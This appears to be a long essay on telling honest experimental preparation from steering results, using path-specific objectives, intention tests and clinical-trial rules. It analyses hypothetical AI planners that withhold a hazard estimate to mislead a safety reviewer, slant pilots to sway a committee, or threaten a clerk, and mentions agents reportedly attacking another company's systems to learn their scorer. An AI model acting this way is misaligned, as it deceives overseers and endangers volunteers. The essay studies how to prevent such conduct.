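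Inbred strains pose a milder problem, because a single strain shows the response rate of only one genetic type, while the overall rate is a weighted sum across all types in the population. If 90% of mice of one type respond, and that type makes up 10% of the wild population, the overall response rate could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, unless there is reason to think the other types respond similarly.

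The reply's call for checking is harder to satisfy. A researcher can restore the missing gene and see whether the lost trait comes back, or prepare bacteria for the microscope in two ways and compare the results. Someone might also compare altered and unaltered specimens in twenty cases where both can be measured. Nineteen matches would suggest that q is about 95%. But a q of 85%, at which the experiment provides only 0.390 bits, would still produce at least nineteen matches about 18% of the time.

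A planner that alters every specimen can no longer make such comparisons to check its model, so a rule that allows alteration should also require that some specimens stay untouched. The assumptions need protection too, because a planner that draws its own diagram can claim more information by leaving out differences between the altered specimen and the original. Even with both safeguards, honest researchers will sometimes be wrong, as the biochemists were about the mesosome. The reply is sound as a standard of good practice, but whether an inference has been checked well enough is a matter of judgment.

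### Revised questions and misled reviewers

A fixed target also has a drawback, because good research often changes its question. When 17 laboratories repeated the pen experiment, they found no effect on the cartoon ratings. A later group suspected that this was because participants had been told they were being filmed. It ran the experiment both ways and found the effect only among people who hadn't been told about filming. Feest observes that a factor that distorts the answer to one question can become the subject of the next.

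Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A planner scored on whatever question its supervisors currently endorse poses the same danger, because it could persuade them to endorse an easier one. If the supervisors instead start a new campaign for each revised question and keep scoring the old campaign on its original question, they can change their minds without giving the planner a reason to influence them.

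With the target fixed in this way, the uncounted removal, the coin toss and the protein added to a sample earn no credit under the criterion. Neither does influencing people when they are the target. For example, a pollster who wants to know how many voters support a bill, but argues with them before asking, has changed the quantity being measured.

But most of the people who control an experiment aren't its target. In the liver example, the planner misled the safety reviewer but didn't change the target or the assay's reading, so the learning is uninfluenceable in the sense defined above, and therefore unriggable. The definition restricts what may determine the answer, but not how the planner gets permission to run the experiment.

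## Acting through people and other protected parts of the world

Another criterion, meant to protect people such as the safety reviewer, depends on how a step leads to more information. A planner may get credit for information gained through better equipment and materials, but not for information gained by changing a delicate variable, which is a part of the world that the planner's designers don't want it to use as a means. The reviewer's opinion of a hazard could be a delicate variable. The planner may still respond to changes in such a variable.

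### How path-specific objectives work

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this idea into a way of scoring actions. The paper calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a good score for it and deliberate interference can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. Few people would trust a company to specify which opinions its users ought to hold, so the method leaves opinions unscored and removes any reward for changing them.

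The designer first draws a causal graph that includes the planner's action and its score, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) proved that a planner can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the action through that variable to the score. In their example, a lecturer who wants good test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer may have a reason to control attendance. Student illness also affects the results, but the lecturer's decision doesn't affect who falls ill.

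The designer then marks the delicate variable, Z, and chooses a default action, ā, such as doing nothing or following a policy that people already trust. The last step is to score each candidate action a in an altered model, where the action has all its usual effects except those on Z:

ordinary score = E[ U(a, Z_a) ]

path-specific score = E[ U(a, Z_ā) ]

Here U is the planner's total reward, Z_a is the value Z takes after action a, and Z_ā is the value it would have taken after the default action. Since Z_ā is the same for every candidate action, no candidate can score better by changing Z. The fixed-target criterion works the same way, with the target quantity as the delicate variable. Farquhar and colleagues count uninfluenceable learning among the proposals their method generalizes.

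They suggest three ways to estimate the default. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under the trusted policy. A designer who can't do that can forecast how Z tends to change by itself, or freeze it at its present value. In every case, the default must not depend on anything that the candidate action affects.

In their first test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets there late and earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can barge the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path. By the ordinary score, barging is worthwhile for the same reason as making a reagent, because it makes the next step worth much more.

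Farquhar and colleagues treated the person's position as the delicate variable and set its default to "on the path". In the altered model, the person stays there even after the agent barges into them, so the short path gives no reward and the long path is the best choice.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | After deducting 11 for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
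| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last column shows what the designers would have wanted if they had thought of penalizing barging. Farquhar and colleagues concede that in a case this simple, the designers could have added the penalty. The agent in the third row sometimes barges by accident, and then takes the short path because the person is no longer in the way.

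### The reagent and the permit rescored

The two matching campaigns each score 0.714 bits, one by making a reagent and the other by winning a permit after withholding a hazard estimate. In the permit campaign, the application affects the reviewer's belief about the hazard, which affects whether the laboratory gets the permit it needs for the invasive assay. Suppose the designer marks that belief as delicate and sets its default to what the reviewer would believe after reading a complete application. A reviewer who had seen the estimate would refuse the permit, so in the altered model the laboratory doesn't get one and has time for only one run of the poor assay.

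| Campaign | Ordinary score (bits) | Path-specific score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reagent, then run the blood assay | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Apply without the estimate | 0.714 | 0.029 |
| Apply with the estimate | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Run the poor assay twice | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The reagent keeps its value because it doesn't work through the reviewer. The omission loses nearly all of its value, and neither a more accurate invasive assay nor a better-hidden omission would restore any of it. If the laboratory can't make the reagent, the planner runs the poor assay twice. Getting that result with a penalty for deception would have required the designer to set the penalty above 0.657 bits, but here there is no penalty to set.

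The rule that the default can't depend on the candidate action also stops a planner from gaining by staying ignorant. If the default were "the reviewer reads whatever the planner has", a planner could avoid estimating the hazard and then truthfully submit everything it knew, and the application would score 0.714 bits again. The planner gains nothing this way when the default action includes making the estimate.

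The method also helps in the example of the compound with a 30% chance of being active. There, the planner preferred a slanted pilot because it was more likely to get a committee to fund a follow-up worth 5 bits. If we treat the committee's belief as delicate and set its default to what the committee would believe after a fully revealing pilot, the follow-up goes ahead 30% of the time whichever pilot the planner runs. The slanted pilot then scores 0.281 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.78 bits, while the revealing one still scores 2.38. A rule against deceiving the committee would not have changed the planner's choice, because the committee knew exactly how the slanted pilot worked.

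The agent that barged by accident has a more worrying counterpart in the laboratory. Suppose the planner sends a complete application, but the page with the estimate is lost in the post and the reviewer grants the permit. A planner that freezes the reviewer's belief at its present value will now use the permit, much as the agent took the short path. This kind of responsiveness, which Farquhar and colleagues say designers often want, leads the planner to run a dangerous procedure on a permit granted by mistake. Keeping full disclosure as the default at every step would prevent this, because the reviewer would still refuse in the altered model.

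### Harm without a motive

Removing the reward for changing something doesn't stop a planner from changing it. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a simulated recommender system from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. Neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who click visit more often, and users grow more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. This selection favours networks that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

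The researchers marked the users' preferences as delicate but left loyalty unprotected, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They then selected networks by how well each would have done if preferences had followed their default course. In 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, whichever of the three ways of estimating the default they used. Recommendations remained about as accurate, and loyalty changed much as before.

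But the drift did not stop, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users always come to like what they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics often and so changes them faster, whether or not it is rewarded for the change. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Proving that a variable is stable is much harder than proving that it is unstable, which takes only one example of harm.

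A planner can harm a neighbouring laboratory without having any incentive to do so. Suppose a bottle holds 10 millilitres of an ingredient. The planner needs 6 to make a batch of its reagent, and the laboratory next door needs 5. The planner takes 6 and leaves only 4, because it scores 0.714 bits whether or not the neighbour's experiment fails. No arrow leads from the neighbour's shortage to the score, so there is no incentive to remove. Marking the level in the bottle as delicate would make matters worse. The altered model would keep the level at 10 however much the planner took, so a plan to make four batches would score as though the bottle never ran out. Protecting the neighbour requires a different kind of rule, such as a quota.

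Some side effects are also systematic. In *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Armstrong and Gorman criticized a similar proposal by Carey and colleagues for this reason. If a delicate variable is statistically linked to the score, a system may act as though it were steering that variable even when it gets no credit for it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this point. In their example, the articles that most interest a user also happen to be radicalizing, so a system scored only on interest would recommend them.

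Path-specific scoring also gives the planner no incentive to inform the reviewer, though it removes the incentive to mislead them. Suppose the invasive assay is safe enough that the reviewer would approve it after reading the hazard estimate. In the altered model, applications with and without the estimate both score 0.714 bits, so the planner leaves the estimate out if writing it up carries any penalty.

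### Choosing what to protect

Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of which variables to treat as delicate "a complicated ethical decision" and suggest several possible grounds for it. There may be no acceptable ranking of the outcomes, as with political views, or the law may forbid deliberate influence, as with market prices. Sometimes an institution works only if people keep to their roles, as when a judge applies the law without regard to the political consequences. This last ground applies to a safety reviewer, since a review is of little use if the applicant controls the reviewer's opinion.

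Protecting everything in people's minds would be far too broad. Training a technician might cut the poor assay's error rate from 40% to 5%, as the reagent does. If the technician's skill is delicate, the training's value drops from 0.714 bits to 0.029. Recruiting volunteers would also lose its value, because it works by changing what people know and decide. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. The software has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless otherwise.

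The choice of variable matters even with the reviewer. Suppose the designer marks the permission as delicate instead of the reviewer's belief, with "no permit" as its default. Withholding the estimate then loses its value, but so does a complete and accurate application for a safe procedure, because both work by obtaining permission. If the belief is the delicate variable and full disclosure is its default, the accurate application keeps its 0.714 bits. The graph alone therefore doesn't distinguish honesty from deception. The designer adds that distinction by choosing a default in which the reviewer knows the relevant facts.

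Treating too few parts of the world as delicate leaves other routes open. If only the reviewer's belief about the hazard is delicate, the planner could persuade the head of department to appoint a reviewer who approves everything. The new reviewer would grant the permit even after reading the estimate, so the plan would score 0.714 bits. Training methods that cut off certain routes can leave similar gaps. *MONA* (2025), for instance, describes a method that rewards each step partly by an overseer's approval and ignores later results. It includes a proof that this removes the incentive to control later states of the world but not the incentive to control the approval itself.

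The record of the experiment needs different treatment, because everything the planner learns passes through it. If the whole record were delicate, no experiment would be worth anything. A designer could instead protect the step that copies readings into the record, with faithful copying as the default. Altering an entry would then leave the score unchanged, but a better assay would still raise it.

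The method also requires somebody to estimate what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't reveal path-specific effects that unfold over more than one step. Simulations can, if the simulator is accurate. A laboratory can't have the same reviewer judge the same application twice, once with the estimate and once without. It could show the complete file to a second reviewer, but the two might disagree for reasons unrelated to the estimate.

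### The reasons for an action

A criterion of intention depends on why the planner took a step, so it might seem to need no list of protected variables. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention without relying on consciousness or feelings. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good had it guaranteed the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the money were certain to arrive anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will.

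Suppose the reviewer were certain to underestimate the hazard whatever the application contained. A complete application would then win the permit and yield 0.714 bits, as much as the incomplete one. By this test, the planner withheld the estimate in order to make the reviewer underestimate the hazard. Any bleeding the volunteer suffers after the invasive assay is a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car, because guaranteeing the bleeding would not make a complete application more attractive.

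Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its score. Carey and colleagues gave the same condition for an incentive to control a variable, so a criterion of intention leaves out the same harms as path-specific scoring, including the volunteer's bleeding and the neighbour's shortage of the ingredient. Lawyers also use a wider notion, indirect intent, which includes the nearly certain side effects of what somebody directly intends. A man who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. Indirect intent would cover the neighbour's shortage, provided the planner had predicted it.

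A planner's model of the world is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes course. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent collects a coin that is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers placed the coin in front of one agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course.

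Ward and colleagues tried the same approach on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at yellow fruit. It stopped once the user had said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple" instead. An auditor could similarly test a laboratory planner by telling it that the reviewer has already agreed. If the hazard estimate then appears in the application, the planner had probably been leaving it out to get the permit. If the estimate is still missing, carelessness or a habit of writing short applications becomes a more likely explanation.

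But the guarantee can change more than the auditor intends. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A planner that learns of an approval might likewise write differently for reasons unrelated to the reviewer.

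A planner that seeks only information can still have unacceptable intentions, because it can intend to get that information by improper means. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents that attacked another company's systems in July 2026 seemed to do so mainly to learn how their automated scorer worked.

Honest applicants also intend to influence the reviewer. Even a scrupulous team might not apply if the permit were guaranteed, so by this test it applies in order to get permission. A ban on intending to change the reviewer's mind would therefore rule out every application. The criterion must also depend on how the applicant tries to influence the reviewer.

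### Open, covert and forced influence

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective. Covertness is how unaware the person is of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is the hardest to define, because people disagree about which changes are bad.

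| Action | Incentive | Intent to influence | Covert | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate application for a safe assay | Yes | Yes | No | Little |
| Withholding the hazard estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Risk of bleeding |
| Losing the estimate by accident | Yes | No | Yes | Risk of bleeding |
| Threatening the clerk who holds the keys | Yes | Yes | No | Distress to the clerk |

Incentive is present in every row, since a permit or a set of keys raises the score however the planner gets it. Intent separates the deliberate omission from the accident, but groups the honest applicant with the deceiver. Covertness works better because it separates those two. Carroll and colleagues consider it a likely requirement for manipulation. On their account, a person who is aware of the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't.

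It is less clear what has to be hidden for an act to count as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from them. Withholding the estimate might not meet that definition, because the reviewer knows the planner's objective is to get permission to collect data, and the planner has hidden only a fact about the assay.

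An applicant can also hide something without saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. In the laboratory, an applicant might truthfully write that none of the last forty volunteers bled, but omit that all forty were under 30 and the next one is 75. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal the omission.

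Concealment isn't always improper, either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against linking the two too closely. The researchers in the pen experiment had a good reason to mislead participants about its purpose, and a board that understands such a plan can approve it beforehand. The definition of preparation therefore requires openness to the people responsible for the work, not to everyone involved.

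Checking for harm is a poor substitute for checking for openness. Most volunteers might go through the invasive assay without bleeding, and in those cases a criterion based on actual harm would not rule out misleading the reviewer. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a related argument about much more powerful systems. He argues that an agent with the fixed goal of promoting human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but could still have a reason to make its overseers less likely to use their power to stop it, which need not hurt anyone. His argument assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep them well informed.

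A workable test for honest persuasion is whether the reviewer would make the same decision after learning everything about how the planner put its case together. The withheld estimate fails this test, and so do the forty young volunteers if the reviewer would have wanted to know their ages. An accurate application passes, even if its author badly wants approval. Threats and bribes need a separate rule because this test does not rule them out. The threatened clerk, for example, already knows everything and would hand over the keys again.

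Honest persuasion can pass this test and still not raise a path-specific score. Suppose a complete but badly written application for a safe assay has a 50% chance of approval, and a clear diagram would raise that to 90% by correcting a misunderstanding. If the laboratory runs the poor assay after a refusal, the diagram raises the ordinary score from 0.371 to 0.645 bits. Under path-specific scoring, if the reviewer's belief is treated as delicate and the default is what they would believe after reading the badly written version, both applications score 0.371. A default based on the clearer version would give both 0.645. Whatever the default, drawing the diagram doesn't raise the planner's score, so a laboratory that wants clear applications has to require them.

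## How clinical trials draw the line

For decades, clinical researchers have had to separate preparation from steering. A company that tests its own drug usually hopes for a particular answer, yet it chooses the patients and the doses. It also needs permission from regulators, ethics boards and the patients. Under the rules that have developed, organizers may remove patients before the comparison begins, change a trial halfway through and even infect volunteers on purpose, if they meet certain conditions.

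### Run-in periods

In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment and which get the alternative. Some trials begin with a run-in period, before patients are randomized. For a few weeks every candidate takes a placebo or one of the drugs, and the organizers then drop some of the candidates. *Application and impact of run-in studies* (Fralick, Avorn and colleagues, 2018) lists four kinds of patients whom run-ins remove: those who don't take their pills, those who improve on a placebo, those who don't respond to the drug and those who can't tolerate it.

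A run-in compares no treatments, so its value lies in the trial that follows. Patients who don't take the new drug get no benefit from it, and a trial with many such patients can miss a real effect. If a third of patients never took their pills, the average effect would shrink to two-thirds of its size, and the trial would need about 2.25 times as many patients to detect it. *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials* reports that in ASCEND, a trial run by post, more than 40% of eligible people who began the placebo run-in never reached randomization, and that including them would have caused a "catastrophic loss of statistical power".

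A run-in can also prepare the staff without removing any patients. *Health services changes* describes a trial of a telephone physiotherapy service in which each physiotherapist needed about 42 calls before the average call settled at around 25 minutes. This run-in resembled calibrating an instrument, but it turned out to be unnecessary for the main question because patients benefited equally from the service in both phases.

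Removing patients is more contentious because it determines which patients the trial will observe. *Angiotensin–Neprilysin Inhibition versus Enalapril in Heart Failure* (McMurray, Packer and colleagues, 2014) reports PARADIGM-HF, a trial that compared a new heart-failure drug, LCZ696, with an established one, enalapril. Every candidate took enalapril for about two weeks and then LCZ696 for about four, without knowing which drug they were taking.

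| Stage | Entered | Left or omitted | Deaths among those who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enalapril run-in | 10,513 | 1,102 | 49 |
| LCZ696 run-in | 9,419 | 977 | 47 |
| Randomization | 8,442 | 43 | – |
| Analysis | 8,399 | – | – |

The run-in included 10,521 people, eight of whom skipped enalapril and took only LCZ696. Before randomization, 2,079 people (20%) left, including 1,262 with side effects or abnormal test results. The 43 patients omitted later were six without a valid randomization and 37 from four sites that closed after serious breaches of good practice. The researchers decided to omit them before the trial ended and the results were known.

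Over a median of 27 months, 21.8% of the LCZ696 group died of cardiovascular causes or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 26.5% of the enalapril group.

### Who the results apply to

Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea (1998), in *Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials*, accept that results like these are valid, because randomization comes after the removals and the two groups are still comparable. They object that the results apply to a group that doctors can't easily recognize. A doctor can see whether a patient is over 65, but usually can't tell who would have failed a run-in, and studies show that doctors are poor at predicting who will take their pills.

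They offer a simple correction. Let RP be the share of people entering the run-in who go on to randomization, and suppose the others would have had no benefit from the treatment. Then

revised relative risk = RP × observed relative risk + (1 − RP)

In the Physicians' Health Study, a trial of aspirin among American doctors, the run-in removed 33% of candidates. The risk of a heart attack in the aspirin group was 0.56 times that in the placebo group. The correction raises this ratio to 0.71, and the number of people who must take aspirin for a year to prevent one heart attack rises from 541 to 807.

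For PARADIGM-HF, RP is 0.80. The correction raises the relative risk from 0.82 to 0.86 and the number of patients to treat to prevent one death or hospital admission from 21 to about 27. This assumes that the patients who dropped out would have done equally well on either drug. They might have done worse on the new one, since *Neprilysin Inhibitors in Heart Failure* reports that people with lower blood pressure, poorer kidney function or more severe disease were more likely to drop out.

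A run-in can distort side-effect results even more. In an American trial of carvedilol, another heart drug, 5.7% of patients on the drug stopped because of adverse reactions after randomization, compared with 7.8% on placebo, so carvedilol looked better tolerated than placebo. When Pablos-Méndez and colleagues added the 60 nonfatal adverse events from the run-in, the rate became 5.1 per 1,000 patient-weeks for carvedilol and 2.8 for placebo. They present this as the least favourable scenario, because the run-in had no control group and some of the events might have happened without the drug.

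Giving everyone the drug first can also change the question, because the trial then compares continuing the drug with stopping it and doesn't test the effect of starting it. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues cite a trial of the heart drug digoxin in which patients who stopped were 5.9 times as likely to get worse as those who continued. In another trial, patients who started digoxin had a risk of hospital admission only 28% lower than those on placebo. Under the fixed-target criterion, these are different targets, and anyone who measured the effect of stopping and reported it as the effect of starting would fail.

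Defenders of run-ins have good replies. McMurray and colleagues point out that many doctors prescribe too little enalapril. Their run-in ensured that LCZ696 was compared with a dose of enalapril known to save lives, which made the test harder for the new drug. Run-ins also resemble everyday practice, in which doctors try a drug for a few weeks and continue only if the patient tolerates it.

Pablos-Méndez and colleagues agree that a run-in can make a trial more realistic, citing the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial as an example. In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack and kept them on the drugs if the irregular beats became rarer. The trial copied this practice by randomizing only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. More patients died on the drugs than on placebo. Without the run-in, doctors could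 have dismissed a disappointing result by saying that the drugs hadn't suppressed the patients' irregular heartbeats.

The statistical evidence is inconclusive. According to ReachMD, Desai and colleagues found in a 2016 analysis that the exclusions in PARADIGM-HF did not affect the size of the benefit. Such an analysis has to infer how the excluded patients would have fared, because nobody randomized them. *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* (Murphy, O’Donnell and colleagues, 2022) compared 66 cardiovascular trials with run-ins to 111 without. The average relative risk was 0.83 with a run-in and 0.88 without. The ratio between them was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.01), so the difference could be due to chance.

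Murphy and colleagues conclude that any distortion is too small to matter for medical guidelines. But the correction formula also predicts a small distortion. The run-ins typically removed about 13% of candidates, which would turn a relative risk of 0.83 into 0.85, a ratio of about 0.97. The study rules out a large effect but gives no reason to doubt the critics' arithmetic.

More troubling, only 38 of the 66 trials with run-ins reported how many people they had excluded. Without that number, a reader can't do the calculation above and is in the same position as the learner whose pharmacy kept no count of the patients it removed from its register, although here the comparison between the randomized groups is still valid.

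### Choosing patients who are likely to show an effect

A run-in is one form of enrichment, which means selecting patients in whom an effect will be easier to detect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) defines enrichment as the prospective use of any patient characteristic that makes a trial more likely to detect a drug effect "if one is in fact present" (quoted in BioPharm International).

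The condition at the end of the definition matters because honest enrichment raises the chance of finding a real effect without raising the chance of a false positive. Suppose a drug helps only the quarter of patients who carry a certain gene. The average effect in an unselected trial is a quarter as large as among carriers, so that trial needs about 16 times as many patients as a trial in carriers alone. If the drug helps nobody, a randomized trial in carriers has the same 5% chance of a false positive as a trial in everyone.

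PARADIGM-HF also required patients to have raised levels of a hormone associated with heart failure. McMurray and colleagues say they did this so that there would be enough deaths and hospital admissions for the comparison. This is like moving a sensor to where there is something to measure.

According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA says that a critical question with enrichment is almost always how much data a sponsor needs from the patients it didn't select. The sponsor should also consider whether the drug might help a broader group, which a trial in gene carriers alone can't show, however many carriers it includes.

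### Looking at the results early

Checking the results as they come in, and stopping once they look good, raises the chance of finding an effect that isn't real. If researchers test once, at the conventional 5% level, they will wrongly declare a difference in 5% of trials of two equally good treatments. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the corresponding error rates for researchers who test repeatedly, at equal intervals, and stop at the first significant result.

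| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain. (A Bayesian learner with a correct model doesn't have this problem.)

The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. Let Z be the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and suppose the researchers plan K looks. Pocock's rule stops the trial at look k if

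|Z| ≥ c

while a rule by O'Brien and Fleming, which *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets beside it, stops if

|Z| ≥ c √(K/k)

with a different constant c. Each constant is chosen to keep the overall rate of false positives at 5%. With five looks, Pocock's rule amounts to testing at about the 1.6% level every time. O'Brien and Fleming's rule is extremely strict at the first look, at about 0.0005%, and relaxes to about 4% at the last.

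The PARADIGM-HF team planned three early looks at the data, after a third, a half and two-thirds of the expected events. Stopping for benefit required a one-sided P value below 0.0001 at the first look and below 0.001 at the other two, for both cardiovascular deaths and the main outcome. Added together, these limits put the chance of stopping by mistake at no more than 0.21%. The results crossed the limit at the third look, in March 2014.

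The rules also restrict who sees the early results. A doctor who knows that the new drug is doing better may enrol different patients or judge their symptoms differently. In PARADIGM-HF, a separate monitoring committee reviewed the data and told the two lead investigators when the results had crossed the limit. A change of plan can also reveal results, since a sudden increase in the number of patients suggests that the effect is smaller than the organizers hoped. GMP Compliance's *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* reports that the FDA suggests trial sites might be told only that enrolment hasn't reached its target, and not what the new target is.

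Controlling false positives doesn't make the estimated effect accurate. When a trial stops because its results look unusually good, chance has probably made the drug look better than it is. Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found a difference of about 30% in relative risk between trials that stopped early and those that didn't.

Trials may also change their size, their doses or the patients they enrol in response to early data. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common standards for drug regulators and companies, has drafted a guideline, E20, on such adaptive designs. Eglovitch (2025), in *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials*, reports that the guideline defines these designs by their "prospectively planned modifications". The organizers may choose between options based on the data, but they must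 first write down the options and the rule for choosing, which gives their plan the same form as a lookahead planner's policy.

E20 is not yet in force. The ICH endorsed *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* as a consultation draft in June 2025, and the FDA published its version, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, that September, labeled "Not for implementation". In August 2026 the European Medicines Agency's page, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, still carried a request for input. Companies broadly welcomed the draft, but Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports complaints that justifying an adaptive design would take more effort than justifying a fixed one.

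### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Human challenge trials involve far more drastic preparation. Researchers deliberately infect healthy people, because waiting for natural infections is slow and most participants would otherwise never catch the disease. Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London explained in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* that a British government task force commissioned a consortium in early 2020 to develop such a trial for COVID-19. Killingley and colleagues published the main results in 2022.

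*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* describes the precautions in a trial of 36 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 with no known previous infection or vaccination. Doctors screened the volunteers' hearts, lungs, blood, kidneys and livers for risk factors. After being infected through the nose, the volunteers stayed in quarantine for at least 14 days and could leave only after two consecutive days of swabs with no detectable virus. Six of the first volunteers were assigned an antiviral drug pre-emptively. Follow-up lasted about a year.

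Two recruits developed antibodies before the researchers could infect them, which left 34. According to *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection*, 18 of the 34 developed a sustained infection and none became seriously ill. The paper's analysis of immune cells left out one participant for lack of consent, although that participant's data would have been useful.

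The information score and the safety rules conflict over the choice of dose. Suppose a vaccine is equally likely to do nothing or to prevent 70% of infections. If a dose infects 53% of unprotected people, as this one did, each vaccinated volunteer yields 0.114 bits of information. In an ordinary trial where 1% of unprotected people catch the virus, each yields about 0.0014 bits, roughly one-eightieth as much. A dose that infected every unprotected person would yield 0.493 bits per vaccinated volunteer, if the vaccine still worked equally well. A planner scored only on information would therefore keep raising the dose.

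*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed trials of this kind. For statistical reasons, the dose should infect most people who receive a placebo, but for ethical reasons it should not make them more ill than natural infection would. *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics* reports that the British team used the lowest dose it could measure in a laboratory culture.

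Screening out vulnerable people protected them, but it also meant the trial could show only how the virus behaves in healthy young adults without immunity, not how it behaves in a care home. Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, later addressed a different question by infecting people who already had antibodies.

### What each condition can detect

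Five working conditions recur in these trials: a stated target, a plan fixed in advance, disclosure, consent and independent review.

When a trial states its target question, readers can directly identify one kind of steering, which is substituting a different question. The run-in in PARADIGM-HF was preparation if the question is whether LCZ696 beats enalapril in people who can tolerate both. If the question is about everyone with heart failure, the same run-in biases the selection unless the report accounts for it. Stating the target question does not help expose a forged reading or a misled safety reviewer.

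A plan fixed in advance lets readers see when researchers made a choice. Researchers often preregister a study by depositing the question and the main methods in a public registry before the results come in. The PARADIGM-HF team registered its trial, and the journal published the protocol and analysis plan with the results. Murphy and colleagues also published a protocol. One of their later analyses found a statistically significant difference between trials with and without run-ins, but they labelled it as an exploratory analysis added after the fact, and the difference lost significance once they adjusted for other factors. A reader who saw that analysis alone would have reached a different conclusion.

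A departure from the plan isn't necessarily steering, though. Following the plan doesn't prove honesty either, because the prosecutor who designed an investigation to get as many convictions as possible could have registered every witness and forensic test beforehand.

Disclosure mostly makes steering visible, but sometimes it also fixes the problem. Readers can allow for a question that a researcher has openly narrowed, but a researcher who admits to threatening the clerk doesn't undo the threat. Disclosure also depends on measurement. *Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials* found that trials often use bias-prone methods to measure whether candidates take their pills, so even a full count of exclusions may rest on poor data.

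Checking for consent does identify a wrong that can't be seen in the data. Giving the virus secretly to the same 34 people would have produced much the same readings. In PARADIGM-HF, 271 people withdrew consent during the run-in, and the organizers had to let them go even if losing them harmed the trial. But the value of consent depends on what the volunteer has been told. In the liver example, a volunteer who never saw the hazard estimate has agreed to a safer procedure than the one the laboratory will carry out.

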